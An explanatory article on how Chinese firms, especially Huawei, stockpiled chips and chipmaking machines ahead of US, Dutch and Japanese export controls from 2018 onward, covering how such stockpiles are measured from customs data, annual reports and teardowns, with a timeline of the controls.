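# Stockpiling of chips and chipmaking equipment by Chinese firms since 2018

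## How a stockpile is recognised and measured

Since 2018, Chinese companies have repeatedly bought chips and chipmaking machines ahead of American, Dutch and Japanese export controls, which ban certain sales abroad or require a licence for them. Huawei, which makes telephones and network equipment, stockpiled components before a US cutoff in September 2020. Chinese chipmakers later did something similar with foreign machines, and by 2026 their plants held several hundred of the most advanced chip-printing machines they have been able to buy. Analysts disagree about how much of this was hoarding and how long the stocks can last. The buyers do not publish what they hold, so outsiders have to rely on customs and accounting figures collected for other purposes.

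### Who designs chips, who makes them and who makes the machines

A chip usually passes through several companies. Designers such as Nvidia and AMD in the United States, or Huawei's subsidiary HiSilicon, draw the circuits with specialised software, and most own no factory. They send the design to a foundry, a company that makes chips to other firms' designs, such as TSMC in Taiwan or SMIC in China. The foundry prints the circuits on silicon wafers in a plant called a fab, then cuts each wafer into individual chips, called dies. Memory makers such as South Korea's Samsung and SK Hynix run their own fabs. Engineers call each generation of the technology a node and label it in nanometres (nm), with smaller numbers for more advanced chips.

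The fabs buy their machines from a small group of toolmakers. *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*, a study by the Washington research institute CSIS, lists the six largest by revenue: Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA in the United States, Tokyo Electron and Advantest in Japan, and ASML in the Netherlands. ASML specialises in lithography scanners, which use light to print circuit patterns on wafers. Its immersion DUV scanners, which use deep-ultraviolet light with a layer of water between lens and wafer, are the most advanced that Chinese fabs have been able to buy. The most advanced chips need extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) scanners, which ASML has never delivered to China.

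China relied on foreign suppliers at each of these steps. *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains* (Khan, 2021) put China's share of world chipmaking capacity at 20 percent in 2020, but foreign companies owned more than 40 percent of that capacity, and China made only a minority of the chips it consumed. Its designers had reached 7nm while its fabs had produced a small amount at 14nm, so a firm like Huawei could design a chip that no fab in China could make. The design software came from the United States, and photoresists, the light-sensitive chemicals that lithography requires, came from Japan, the United States and South Korea. Fabs needed scanners from the Netherlands or Japan for mass production at 28nm and below. China's own scanner maker, Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment, had reportedly built a 90nm machine, but no fab used its tools for mass production.

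Khan was writing in January 2021, and China's dependence on foreign equipment was probably a little greater in 2018, since Chinese toolmakers grew quickly in between. They were still small in 2023, when CSIS estimates they supplied 9.6 percent of the equipment that customers in China bought. The research firm Bernstein put the share at 15 percent.

### Hoarding, buying early and ordinary buying

A stockpile is a quantity of goods that a firm has bought beyond its normal working needs and holds against a future loss of supply. Front-running means buying early because buyers expect a control or a government has announced one that is not yet in force. The two often occur together, but either can occur without the other. If a chipmaker hears of a coming ban, buys ten machines a year ahead of plan and puts them all to work, it has front-run the ban but has no stockpile. If it leaves six of them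 in their crates, those six are a stockpile.

Three ordinary kinds of buying can look like stockpiling from outside. Every manufacturer keeps some working stock to cover late deliveries and busy months, and this stock grows with sales. An expanding chipmaker needs more machines whether or not any government threatens to withhold them. Toolmakers with long order books also deliver late, so a machine may arrive during a scare over export controls even though the fab ordered it before the scare began.

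China's machine purchases in 2023 show how hard it is to distinguish stockpiling from ordinary expansion. David and Stewart (2024), in *China Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment Import Analysis*, counted a record $42.5 billion of imports that year and related them to a wave of new fabs for older kinds of chip. CSIS, looking at toolmakers' sales in China over a longer period, thought the most likely explanation was that Chinese firms had bought machines early to avoid future controls. Both explanations could apply to the same machine. In July 2024, the heads of ASML and ASM, another Dutch toolmaker, told investors that Chinese customers were struggling to absorb what they had bought. CSIS inferred from this that many machines were probably still waiting to be installed. That inference is reasonable, but it relies on suppliers' remarks, and nobody had counted the uninstalled machines.

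Another possible test is whether purchases fall after a surge. A firm that bought early to get ahead of an export control should buy less later, whereas a firm in the middle of a long expansion may keep buying. But the control also reduces purchases once it takes effect, so a fall is good evidence of stockpiling only if the goods stayed legal or the feared control never came.

Governments also help to create early buying. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department office that writes export rules, takes time to draft them, and Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) notes that this may signal to firms what is coming. BIS sometimes also issues general licences that let sales continue for a period after a rule takes effect. The same report describes a Chinese measure with a similar effect. In 2020, China's competition regulator approved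 a merger on the condition that Nvidia let Chinese customers buy a year's supply of its processors. A large order on those terms might reflect this standing right to buy as much as a sudden fear of losing supply.

### Months of cover

The usual measure of a stock of chips is how long it would last:

months of cover = stock on hand ÷ monthly use

A hypothetical phone maker that holds 24 million processors and uses 4 million a month has six months of cover. If it halved production, the same processors would last twelve months. If it normally keeps two months' supply at the full rate as working stock, that accounts for 8 million processors, and the other 16 million, or four months' supply, are the stockpile.

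A firm that holds 24 million processors and uses 4 million a month has enough for six months, or eight if a licensed supplier still delivers 1 million a month. But a phone also needs other parts. If the firm has only 12 million radio chips, it can build phones for only three months, unless it finds another radio chip or sells phones without one. A figure for months of cover is therefore of little use unless one knows which part it refers to.

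Outsiders also have to estimate both the stock and its monthly use, and the errors compound. If an analyst estimates the stock at 20 to 28 million and monthly use at 3 to 5 million, the cover could be anywhere from four months to a little over nine.

Halving production, as in the example, is a company's choice. A company facing a cutoff can keep its best chips for its most expensive models, stop making cheap ones, or favour network equipment over phones, giving up sales to make its stock last longer. The date when the stock runs out depends partly on these choices, so an analyst may estimate the stock correctly and still get the date badly wrong. If a chip turns up in a new product three years after a cutoff, the firm may have held three years' supply at its old rate of production, or it may have held one year's supply and cut its output by two thirds.

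### What the evidence can show

Four kinds of evidence carry most of the weight: customs data, the buyers' accounts, the suppliers' sales reports and teardowns of finished products.

Customs data are the broadest source. Countries classify traded goods under a shared numbering system, in which heading 8542 covers integrated circuits (chips) and heading 8486 covers the machines that make them. Heading 8542 includes everything from advanced processors to cheap washing machine controllers, but it misses many AI processors, which are generally shipped on circuit boards or inside servers and counted under the headings for computers and their parts.

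Heading 8486 covers some goods that are not chipmaking equipment and omits some that are. Under the World Customs Organization's *Harmonized System*, it includes machines for making flat panel displays, along with parts and accessories. The USITC, the US trade agency that publishes the American tariff, notes that it also includes machines for making light-emitting diodes and photosensitive devices, a group that includes solar cells. Most chip-testing equipment is classified in chapter 90 instead, according to USITC's *Section XVI*. David and Stewart therefore used the subheadings closest to chipmaking and added two from chapter 90. They warned that their total still included some solar equipment and missed some chipmaking equipment. For scanners, they used two finer Chinese tariff lines, one for "step and repeat aligners" and one for other apparatus that projects circuit patterns. Neither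 line distinguishes immersion scanners from older, simpler models.

Customs officers record the value of a shipment and where it came from, but analysts can learn little from this about who made the goods or who will use them. For 2023, China reported imports of $42.5 billion and its suppliers reported exports of $42.3 billion, but the figures for individual countries matched much less closely.

| Supplier, 2023 | Imports China reported | Exports supplier reported |
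|---|---|---|
| Japan | $11.1 billion | $11.1 billion |
| Netherlands | $7.5 billion | $6.8 billion |
| Singapore | $6.9 billion | $9.0 billion |
| United States | $5.9 billion | $5.3 billion |
| Malaysia | $2.0 billion | $0.7 billion |

Hong Kong reported another $2.4 billion of exports to China. David and Stewart took the gaps for Singapore and Hong Kong as a sign that some goods were passing through from elsewhere. The American figure differs from that of the Congressional Research Service, which used US Census Bureau data and put the same exports at $4.4 billion. The two counts probably use different tariff codes.

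US export figures alone understate American firms' sales of chipmaking equipment to China because they leave out sales made through third countries. According to the Congressional Research Service, American exports of this equipment to China fell from $6.8 billion in 2021 to $4.2 billion in 2024. But CSIS found that over the same years, the three big American toolmakers' revenue grew faster in China than in the rest of the world.

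Import figures may also fail to identify the final user. A Chinese company may take delivery through a subsidiary abroad, and the chips then appear in that country's import figures, not China's. US licence rules have covered such subsidiaries since November 2023, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). D:5 is the US list of countries under arms embargo, which includes China. China's import figures do include a machine bound for a Samsung plant in China, although no Chinese firm bought it.

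A buyer's own accounts measure a stockpile more directly, because a balance sheet values what the company holds on a given day. But the inventory line can include more than chips. Huawei reports "inventories and other contract costs" as one sum, which combines loose components, finished goods and money spent on customers' projects. An analyst can divide this sum by the monthly cost of sales, but that gives months of cover for everything in it combined. A write-down can also reduce the reported value when the number of chips in the warehouse hasn't changed. The inventory line normally leaves out stockpiled machines, because accountants record an uninstalled scanner as a fixed asset under construction, along with half-finished buildings.

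Suppliers report sales by region, often every quarter, and the figures include machines that reach the buyer through a third country. But suppliers' financial years differ. To compare toolmakers' revenue for 2023, David and Stewart had to match one firm's year ending in September 2023 with another's ending in late January 2024. For one Japanese firm, they had only a category called "Other Asia". Regional revenue may also include repair work and products unrelated to chipmaking. Sales come after orders, sometimes by more than a year, so a jump in revenue just before a control takes effect does not show when the customer decided to buy.

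Teardowns provide the most concrete evidence of stockpiling, but also the narrowest. Engineers open a phone or an AI processor, read the markings on each part and photograph the die under a microscope. They can often tell who made a chip, on which node, and in which week it was packaged. An old foreign chip in a new Chinese product is good evidence that the chip was stored, but it doesn't show how many remain. A teardown that finds no old chips is even weaker evidence that a stock has run out, because the firm may be saving them for a different model.

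### Chips are used up and machines are not

A stockpile of chips can be measured in months of cover, which is the number of chips in stock divided by the number used each month. This measure doesn't work for chipmaking equipment, because machines aren't used up the way chips are when they go into phones. A stockpile of machines is instead measured by the number of wafers it can produce each month while the machines run.

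The supplies that the machines need do run out. Khan expected imported equipment to take years to fall into disrepair. He compared photoresists to printer ink, since a fab has to keep replacing them, and thought a ban on them would cut the output of existing fabs sooner than a ban on machines. Months of cover is the right measure for chemicals and spare parts, though not for scanners.

Chipmaking machines also need experts to install and maintain them. Khan describes tools that are room-sized, easily damaged and usually installed with their makers' help. According to CSIS, the big toolmakers have large service businesses that, before October 2022, could help Chinese fabs plan, install, repair and troubleshoot even advanced production lines. A scanner still in its crate when that help stops is worth less than one already running. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales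 to China*, reported on 4 December that congressional leaders had agreed to put the MATCH Act, a bill on chipmaking equipment, into the annual defence bill. The act, which is not yet law, would require companies such as ASML to get US permission to service restricted machines in China.

AI processors fall between the two cases. Before installation they are a stock like any other, but once a company installs them in a data centre they keep working for years, much as a lithography scanner keeps printing.

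### The controls in order

How much firms can buy ahead of a control depends largely on how much notice the government gives. Japan announced its controls on chipmaking machines in March 2023 and began to enforce them in July, and the Dutch left about two months between announcement and effect. By contrast, the think tank FDD (2026) describes letters in April 2026 that immediately barred American toolmakers from supplying several plants of Hua Hong, a large Chinese foundry. A buyer could have prepared for those letters only by guessing that they were coming.

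Some recent measures include deadlines. In September 2025 the bureau published a rule extending its restrictions to affiliates of companies it had already listed, then suspended it. Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026) prolongs the suspension until 10 January 2027, so the affiliates know how long they can count on buying. The bureau has also loosened rules. Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial for certain chips with case-by-case review, and a customer who expects the stricter policy to return has a reason to buy before it does. The latest rule took effect on publication, 19 November 2026, but data centres already serving Chinese companies have 90 days to obtain a licence, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues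 Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

Two US export controls appear repeatedly in the table. Suppliers need a licence to sell controlled goods to organisations on the Entity List. The foreign direct product rule extends US controls to goods made abroad with US technology or equipment.

| Date | Government | Measure | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2018 | US | Restricts sales of US-designed chips to ZTE, a maker of telecoms equipment | CSIS |
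| May 2019 | US | Puts Huawei on the Entity List | Congressional Research Service |
| July 2019 | Netherlands | Withdraws the licence for an EUV scanner for SMIC, at US urging | CSIS |
| May 2020 | US | Extends the foreign direct product rule to chips for Huawei, with a cutoff in September | Congressional Research Service |
| December 2020 | US | Puts SMIC on the Entity List | CSIS |
| October 2022 | US | Controls advanced chips and chipmaking machines for China as a whole | CSIS |
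| July 2023 | Japan | Restricts 23 types of chipmaking equipment | David and Stewart |
| September 2023 | Netherlands | Requires licences for advanced DUV scanners | David and Stewart |
| October 2023 | US | Tightens the 2022 rules on chips and machines, with effect from November | Congressional Research Service |
| December 2024 | US | Controls high-bandwidth memory (stacked memory for AI processors) and more machines | Congressional Research Service |
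| January 2025 | US | Issues a worldwide licensing scheme for AI chips, which it declines to enforce from May | Morrison Foerster |
| April 2025 | US | Requires a licence for Nvidia's H20, an AI processor for the Chinese market; approves sales by August | Congressional Research Service |
| September 2025 | US | Extends restrictions to affiliates of listed firms; suspension runs from November 2025 to January 2027 | Bureau of Industry and Security |
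| January 2026 | US | Moves certain chips for China to case-by-case review | Bureau of Industry and Security |
| April 2026 | US | Halts equipment sales to several Hua Hong plants | FDD |
| May 2026 | US | Confirms that chip licence rules cover Chinese firms' subsidiaries abroad | Crowell & Moring |
| November 2026 | US | Controls chips for data centres that give Chinese firms remote access; adds licence rules for five countries | Morrison Foerster |

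## The ZTE ban and Huawei's first build-up, 2018 to early 2020

ZTE, like Huawei, is based in Shenzhen and sells network equipment and phones. On 15 April 2018 the US Commerce Department imposed a ban of almost seven years on supplying ZTE with American goods, software and technology, according to the law firm Covington's *Department of Commerce Activates Denial Order Against Chinese Telecommunications Company ZTE* (2018). ZTE had agreed in 2017 to pay $1.19 billion for illegally shipping equipment to Iran and North Korea. The Commerce Department's *Secretary Ross Announces Activation of ZTE Denial Order* (2018) gives repeated false statements to US officials as the reason for the ban.

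On 9 May, about three and a half weeks into the ban, ZTE told investors that "the major operating activities of the company have ceased" (Meyer, *One of the World's Biggest Phone Firms Is Stopping Operations*, 2018). It may still have had parts in stock, since American companies supplied only an estimated 25 to 30 percent of its components, according to the legal publisher JD Supra. The ban also covered software, which a stockpile of chips could not have replaced. The Commerce Department lifted the ban in July, after ZTE had paid a $1 billion penalty and put another $400 million in escrow (U.S. Department of Commerce, *Commerce Department Lifts Ban After ZTE Deposits Final Tranche*, 2018).

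By the same measure, Huawei was at least as exposed. It bought more than a third of its components from the United States, for about $11 billion a year, according to Caixin's *How Huawei Prepared for American Sanctions* (2019). Its main advantage was HiSilicon, whose designs could replace some American chips.

After the ZTE ban, Huawei moved orders from Qualcomm to Taiwan's MediaTek from mid-2018 and ordered extra American parts, enough to keep producing for six months under a complete ban, according to Jia Mo, an analyst at the research firm Canalys, in the South China Morning Post's *Huawei’s day of reckoning arrives*. Chinese officials also privately warned Huawei's executives that year to explore non-American alternatives, according to people familiar with the matter in The National's *Huawei built at least a three-month stockpile ahead of Trump ban*.

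### When the extra buying began

Published accounts of when Huawei began stockpiling differ by more than six months. Fortune (2019) reported that Huawei claimed to have been stockpiling since before the ZTE ban. Huawei's *2018 Annual Report* mentions a store of spare parts large enough to support customers' network equipment for its whole working life. Any seller of telecoms networks needs such a store, so this is weak evidence that Huawei was preparing for an American cutoff.

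The National's sources said the hoarding had begun by the middle of 2018. Canalys and the Chinese broker Haitong roughly agreed, writing in May 2019 that Huawei had been storing American parts for almost a year. Cheng, Li and Liu (2019) reported in Nikkei's *Huawei stockpiled 12 months of parts ahead of US ban* that six months earlier, around mid-November 2018, Huawei had told suppliers it wanted a year's supply of crucial components. Its preparations had begun before then. A year later, Nikkei Asian Review's *Huawei builds up 2-year reserve of 'most important' US chips* (2020) instead put the start at the end of 2018, soon after Canada detained Meng Wanzhou, Huawei's finance chief and the founder's daughter, at Washington's request that December.

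Huawei's balance sheet fits the earlier dates better. On 31 December 2018 the company held raw materials worth 35.4 billion yuan, up from 19.0 billion a year before. Had they grown only as fast as revenue, they would have been worth 22.7 billion, which is 12.7 billion yuan (about $1.8 billion) less. If the buying had started only after Meng's arrest, Huawei would have had to order and receive nearly all of that excess within the month. It is much more likely that purchases rose from the summer or autumn and the arrest then sped them up, as Caixin describes. By February 2019 Huawei was telling one assembler of its devices to stock more American parts and double its output of phones. Nikkei's later date may still be right for the Intel and Xilinx chips that its article mainly covered.

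Chinese buyers feared tariffs as well as export controls in 2018. Intel's chief executive, Bob Swan, said that customers in China had "absolutely" stockpiled data-centre chips that year because of the risk of tariffs or export controls, according to Wolf Street (2019). A company's balance sheet does not show which of these risks led it to buy chips early.

### What the annual reports show

Huawei breaks its inventory down in the notes to its yearly accounts. The growth rates below come from those figures.

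| Billion yuan | End of 2017 | End of 2018 | End of 2019 | Growth in 2018 | Growth in 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw materials | 19.0 | 35.4 | 58.5 | 87% | 65% |
| Manufacturing work in progress | 10.8 | 17.1 | 27.1 | 58% | 59% |
| Finished goods | 17.0 | 26.3 | 52.2 | 55% | 99% |
| Dispatched goods and contract work in progress | 21.7 | 11.4 | 20.5 | −47% | 80% |
| Other inventories | 3.9 | 4.3 | 7.0 | 9% | 63% |
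| Other contract costs | none | 2.0 | 2.0 | n/a | −1% |
| Total | 72.4 | 96.5 | 167.4 | 33% | 73% |
| Revenue for the year | about 604 | 721.2 | 858.8 | 19.5% | 19.1% |

The total for 2018 understates the build-up. Contract work in progress fell by almost half that year, probably because a new accounting standard moved unbilled work to a separate line, and this offset much of the rise in parts. Tim Culpan, a columnist, avoided this problem in Bloomberg Opinion's *Global Tech Is Weaker Than It Looks* (2019) by adding raw materials to work in progress. Together they grew by 76 percent in 2018, faster than he thought Huawei could have expected sales to grow even at its most optimistic. The same measure grew by another 63 percent in 2019.

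Everything in the table was worth 167.4 billion yuan, or $23.45 billion, on 31 December 2019, including what Huawei already owned when the year began. The increase over the year was 70.8 billion yuan, or about $10 billion. In May 2020 Nikkei Asian Review wrongly reported the full 167.4 billion yuan as Huawei's spending on stockpiling during 2019, and CnTechPost's *Huawei has stockpiled US chips for 2 years' use including Intel CPU* and Thurrott's *Huawei’s Plan for the U.S. Blacklisting?* repeated the error. Huawei spent far more than either amount on purchases, since Cheng and colleagues put its global procurement at around $67 billion a year.

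Caixin's *Huawei Has a Sanction-Proof Pile of Processors, but They Won’t Last Long* (2020) correctly valued Huawei's inventory at 167.4 billion yuan but described it as chips and other components. Components made up 35 percent of the total if only raw materials are counted, and 51 percent if half-built products are included. That is $8 billion to $12 billion of parts, and Huawei doesn't say how much of this was chips rather than screens, batteries and other parts for phones and base stations.

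Finished goods rose by 25.9 billion yuan in 2019, more than any other line. Some of these may have been phones that Huawei built early while it could still get the parts, and others may have been phones it couldn't sell, because its overseas sales fell sharply once new models lost Google's apps. The accounts don't separate the two.

Huawei's stockpile at the end of 2019 can be roughly estimated at 43 billion yuan, or $6 billion. Its raw materials and work in progress stood at 86 billion yuan, compared with the 42 billion they would have reached if they had only kept pace with revenue from the end of 2017. The estimate is probably too low. Memory prices dropped steeply in 2019, so the same money bought more chips, and parts that assemblers bought at Huawei's request may have stayed on the assemblers' books.

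By Huawei's own measure, its inventory grew from 77 days' worth at the end of 2018 to 111 days' worth a year later. This covers everything from capacitors to finished phones. Huawei could still have held a two-year supply of particular chips, as reported, because a few kinds of chip can be a small part of the total inventory, but it could not have held anything like two years of parts in general.

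### Looking for the stockpile in China's trade figures

If Huawei imported billions of dollars of extra chips in 2018, those purchases should have raised China's imports and reduced its trade surplus. The economist Brad Setser examined this possibility in *Did Huawei's Chip Stockpiling Bring China's 2018 Trade Surplus Down?*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations. The surplus had fallen by more than he expected, and higher commodity prices did not explain all of the fall.

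Setser compared yearly changes in China's imports and exports of manufactured goods. Since 2004, imports had usually grown more slowly than exports because Chinese factories were gradually replacing foreign parts with their own. The European Central Bank and the IMF had found the same pattern. He then compared China's electronics exports with its electronics imports from Japan, Malaysia, South Korea, Taiwan and Singapore, which supply most of the parts. These imports had also lagged in recent years. But in 2017 and 2018, both kinds of import grew somewhat faster than the trend.

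Stockpiling would produce this result, but so would several other things. The main one, which Setser himself noted, is that chip prices had risen, so a proper test would first have to remove the effect of prices from the trade figures. Imports were also already above trend in 2017, before the ZTE ban and before any of the dates that outside sources give for Huawei's buying, so something else must have caused at least that part of the rise.

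The argument also depends on how many chips Huawei bought. Setser quoted Sebastian Hou of the brokerage CLSA, who put its normal needs at 8 to 9 percent of world chip demand. That share would imply purchases of around $40 billion. Gartner (2019) estimated that Huawei bought about half as much in 2018, $21.1 billion of chips, or 4.4 percent of the market. The research firm IHS Markit's figure, given in IEEE ComSoc's *Who Stole 5G Technology?* (2019), was $15.9 billion. The counts may treat HiSilicon's own designs differently, but Setser himself worked from a base of about $20 billion and did not expect the effect on trade to be very large.

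He also passed on reports that Huawei had stored between three months' and a year's worth of chips, which would be worth $5 billion to $21 billion on Gartner's figure. At the end of 2018, all of Huawei's raw materials were worth $5.1 billion, including its ordinary working stock and many things that were not chips. Work in progress was worth another $2.5 billion. Huawei therefore could not have held a year's supply of every chip at that date, and even three months' supply seems a high estimate. Raw materials and work in progress together rose by only about $3.3 billion during 2018, while China's goods surplus was hundreds of billions, so Huawei's buying can explain very little of the fall.

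Hou's estimate for early 2019 has a similar problem. He calculated that Huawei's purchases had added 8 percent to the chip industry's revenue growth in the first quarter, and called this "fake demand", according to PhoneArena's *Huawei built up a year's worth of chip inventory expecting a ban*. Eight percent of a quarter's world chip sales was roughly $8 billion, but Huawei's parts inventory grew by less than $5 billion in all of 2019. Both figures could be right only if much of the stock had gone into products by December or was never on Huawei's books. In June 2019 TSMC's chairman, Mark Liu, told Culpan that he wasn't sure how much of TSMC's recent revenue came from chips that Huawei had put into inventory and how much came from chips it had used in products for its customers.

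### The Entity List entry of May 2019

On 16 May 2019 the US government put Huawei and 68 of its affiliates on the Entity List. The listing imposed a licence requirement at once, even for ordinary commercial goods (Covington, *Commerce Department Adds Huawei and 68 Huawei Affiliates to Entity List*, 2019). Within days the Commerce Department issued a temporary licence that let some sales continue until August (McGrath, *US Grants 90-Day Reprieve for Huawei Suppliers*, 2019).

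Estimates of Huawei's stock at that moment ran from three months to more than a year, but they measured different things. The National's sources said that, by a conservative internal estimate, the whole business could run for at least three months. Huawei's executives thought this might be enough, because they expected a trade deal to restore their supplies. Haitong thought the American parts could last up to a year. Cheng and colleagues reported stocks of six months to more than a year for the parts most at risk from export controls, and at least three months for less crucial ones. If Cheng and colleagues were right, the low and high estimates are compatible, because the whole business can run only until the first essential part runs out.

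Huawei could still get most chips made outside the United States. The licence rule generally didn't cover processors that TSMC made in Taiwan to HiSilicon's designs, even though TSMC used American machines, because coverage of foreign-made goods then depended mainly on how much controlled American content they contained. HiSilicon could supply 80 to 90 percent of Huawei's needs, according to CLSA in *Huawei has enough inventory to ‘weather’ US blacklist for months* (2019), but only as long as TSMC kept making its chips. The US government closed this route with a rule change in May 2020.

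Despite the US restrictions, Huawei spent $20.8 billion on chips in 2019, only 1.8 percent less than in 2018, according to Gartner (2020). The world chip market shrank by 11.9 percent that year, while Apple cut its spending by 12.7 percent and Samsung by 21.4 percent. Since memory had become much cheaper, Huawei probably received more chips than in 2018. Gartner attributed the steady spending to Huawei's success in smartphones, of which it shipped more than 240 million. Stockpiling must have contributed too, though the increase in Huawei's parts inventory that year equaled less than a quarter of its chip spending.

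The listing also made some of the stock useless. Huawei wrote off 3.8 billion yuan of inventory in 2019, up from 5 million in 2018. It said the Entity List entry might prevent it from using certain raw materials and partly finished products. The accounts don't list the parts. A likely cause is that Huawei had plenty of one component but could no longer get another that the same product needed.

### Intel processors and Xilinx chips

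By May 2020 Huawei held enough of certain American chips to last one and a half to two years, according to unnamed sources cited by Nikkei Asian Review. These were Intel's central processors for servers and Xilinx's field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), chips whose circuits a customer can reconfigure after buying them. Huawei used the processors in its growing cloud business and the FPGAs in base stations, the equipment that connects phones to a mobile network.

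Huawei had no good substitute for American server processors or FPGAs. Intel and its American rival AMD made nearly 98 percent of the world's server processors, and the sources knew of no comparable FPGA supplier outside the United States. An executive at one of Huawei's suppliers said that even HiSilicon could not design a chip to compete fully with Xilinx's. HiSilicon's phone processors, however, could already replace Qualcomm's. Stockpiled chips are also better suited to base stations than to phones. Sheng Linghai, an analyst at Gartner, told Caixin that base stations usually have a longer replacement cycle, so sellers lose fewer customers by using old chips.

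After the listing, Huawei could no longer buy these chips directly from the American makers without a licence. It turned to distributors and traders, and sometimes asked its own suppliers to buy for it. It paid far more than the normal price and received only standard versions, without customisation or technical help. Huawei bought memory chips from Samsung, SK Hynix, Micron and Kioxia. One source said that if it needed 100 units a month, it ordered 150 and stored the rest, which would add half a month's supply to its stockpile each month.

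The stock of Intel and Xilinx chips would have required much heavier buying. Nikkei's sources say the stockpiling began in December 2018, 17 months before May 2020. To meet its needs over that time and finish with 18 to 24 months' supply, Huawei would have had to buy 35 to 41 months' worth of chips, more than twice its normal rate. If it started in mid-2018, it would have had to buy at 1.8 to 2 times that rate. A rich company willing to overpay could do this, but Huawei had to rely largely on middlemen for the last year. The sources may also have measured the stock against lower planned production. Huawei has never published the number of chips.

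Paul Triolo of the consultancy Eurasia Group doubted how much such a stockpile could help Huawei, because these chips are constantly redesigned and its rivals would be using newer ones. Huawei had expected to fill part of the gap with its own designs. HiSilicon had introduced a server processor, Kunpeng, at the start of 2019 and had designed custom chips to replace Xilinx's if the stock ran out. People in the industry thought neither matched the American products, and the May 2020 rule stopped Huawei from having them made.

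## The race to the September 2020 cutoff

The US Commerce Department stopped TSMC from making HiSilicon's chips with a rule that took effect on 15 May 2020. It extended the foreign direct product rule and was based on the foundry's equipment rather than the chip's American content. Under the Federal Register's *Export Administration Regulations* (2020), a foundry needed a licence if Huawei or a listed affiliate had produced the design, the fab relied on equipment derived from certain American technology, and the foundry knew the chip was going to Huawei. A second provision covered the designs themselves if Huawei made them with American software.

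TSMC could not escape the rule by replacing a few machines. BIS later explained that the rule covered listed equipment used at any stage of production, including testing, so a single American tester could bring a fab under it. On TSMC's *Q2 2020 Earnings Call* (2020), held on 16 July, an analyst asked whether the company might build an advanced production line without American content in the next five or ten years. Management replied that this would be extremely difficult and that TSMC was not attempting it. TSMC had taken no new orders from Huawei and started no new production for it since 15 May, and did not plan to ship it any wafers after 14 September.

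### Why there was a window

The rule let foundries that had started producing a Huawei chip before 15 May ship it without a licence until 14 September, about 120 days later. The US Department of Commerce's *Commerce Addresses Huawei’s Efforts to Undermine Entity List* said this was meant to spare foreign foundries an immediate economic loss. BIS had worked out the length of the window with chip producers. One commenter asked for six months, which it said was closer to a real production cycle, but BIS refused because no other producer had asked for more time.

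Analysts cited by Perez in *Inside China Tech*, a South China Morning Post column, thought Huawei's first priority was to use the 120 days to stock up. It could do this only to a limited extent with HiSilicon's chips. A Commerce official quoted by Export Compliance Daily said that production had to have begun by 15 May and that the foundry had to complete and ship the goods within the 120 days. Advanced wafers take months to pass through a fab. Huawei could ask TSMC to speed up the wafers it had already started, but it could not add to them.

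Any large stock of HiSilicon chips therefore had to come from orders that Huawei placed before the rule. In July, AnandTech's *TSMC Confirms Halt to Huawei Shipments in September* mentioned widespread speculation that Huawei had placed very large orders with TSMC before the ban.

The May rule did not cover chips that other companies designed, so Huawei could still order phone processors from MediaTek or memory from Korean makers during the summer. On 10 August, Fortune quoted Brady Wang of the research firm Counterpoint, who suspected that MediaTek would ship Huawei many more processors. He considered MediaTek attractive to Huawei because the US government had less power to intervene in its sales, but the government did so a week later.

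### The August rule

On 17 August the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended its rule to chips that Huawei had not designed. *Addition of Huawei Non-U.S. Affiliates to the Entity List* (2020) required a foundry using the listed equipment to get a licence if Huawei was a party to the sale or if the chip would go into anything that Huawei made, bought or ordered, so buying through a middleman did not avoid the rule. BIS also specified that the rule applied to unfinished wafers, so a foundry could not hand over half-made chips for another company to complete.

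The State Department said it wanted to stop Huawei from turning to off-the-shelf chips, as quoted in the law firm White & Case's *BIS Issues Rules on the Scope of Entity List Restrictions*. BIS was also responding to complaints about competition. Under the May rule, a foreign company could sell Huawei a chip while an American company needed a licence to sell it a similar one.

A trade association asked BIS to exempt older technology, such as the radio power amplifiers and switches that foundries make at 28nm and above. BIS refused, so the restriction also covered these cheap but necessary parts. BIS generally intended to deny licences, but it promised to consider applications case by case if the chips could support only 4G or older networks.

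The August rule had its own exemption for production already under way, with the same final shipping date.

| Chips for Huawei | Production had to begin before | Last day to ship without a licence |
|---|---|---|
| HiSilicon designs made at TSMC | 15 May 2020 | 14 September 2020 |
| Other firms' designs, made abroad with listed US-derived equipment | 17 August 2020 | 14 September 2020 |

A supplier that started a wafer for Huawei in mid-August had four weeks to finish it, which is too short for an advanced chip. Huawei's last purchases from other chip companies must therefore have come largely from finished stock and wafers already well into production. Those companies could also send Huawei chips they had made for other customers, an option TSMC did not have with HiSilicon's own designs.

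### Base-station chips

In late September, after the shipments had stopped, Huawei's rotating chairman, Guo Ping, told a press conference that the company had enough chips for base stations (Lee, 2020, *Huawei has sufficient chips for base stations in stock*). Its phones, however, used hundreds of millions of chips a year, and Huawei was still looking for a way to supply them. Guo said it would gladly use Qualcomm's chips if the US government allowed it. Lee called his remarks the first official confirmation of the stockpile, although Huawei had already claimed in 2019 to be storing parts.

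The most detailed account of the base-station stock is in an October 2020 Bloomberg article, republished by TechCentral. It concerns Tiangang, a 7nm chip designed by HiSilicon, which Bloomberg described as the most crucial part of a 5G base station. People familiar with the matter said TSMC began raising production of Tiangang in late 2019. One of them said that TSMC shipped more than 2 million before the cutoff, and that the orders were so large that TSMC executives wondered whether they had underestimated world demand. Both companies declined to comment, so the figure depends on one anonymous source.

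Huawei told Chinese mobile operators that its parts would last through 2021 and beyond, according to the same article. In June the South China Morning Post had reported that Huawei's base-station chips would last until the first half of 2021. Deliveries over the summer may explain some of the difference. The two reports may also cover different parts.

Chinese operators had built 690,000 5G base stations in about a year, and Huawei had won more than half of the state-owned operators' 5G orders in 2020. As a rough estimate, that suggests Huawei needed to supply at least 350,000 base stations a year in China. How long 2 million Tiangang chips would last depends on how many each base station needs, which Bloomberg did not report.

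| Tiangang chips per base station (assumed) | Base stations from 2 million chips | Time at 350,000 a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,000,000 | 5.7 years |
| 3 | 667,000 | 1.9 years |
| 6 | 333,000 | just under 1 year |

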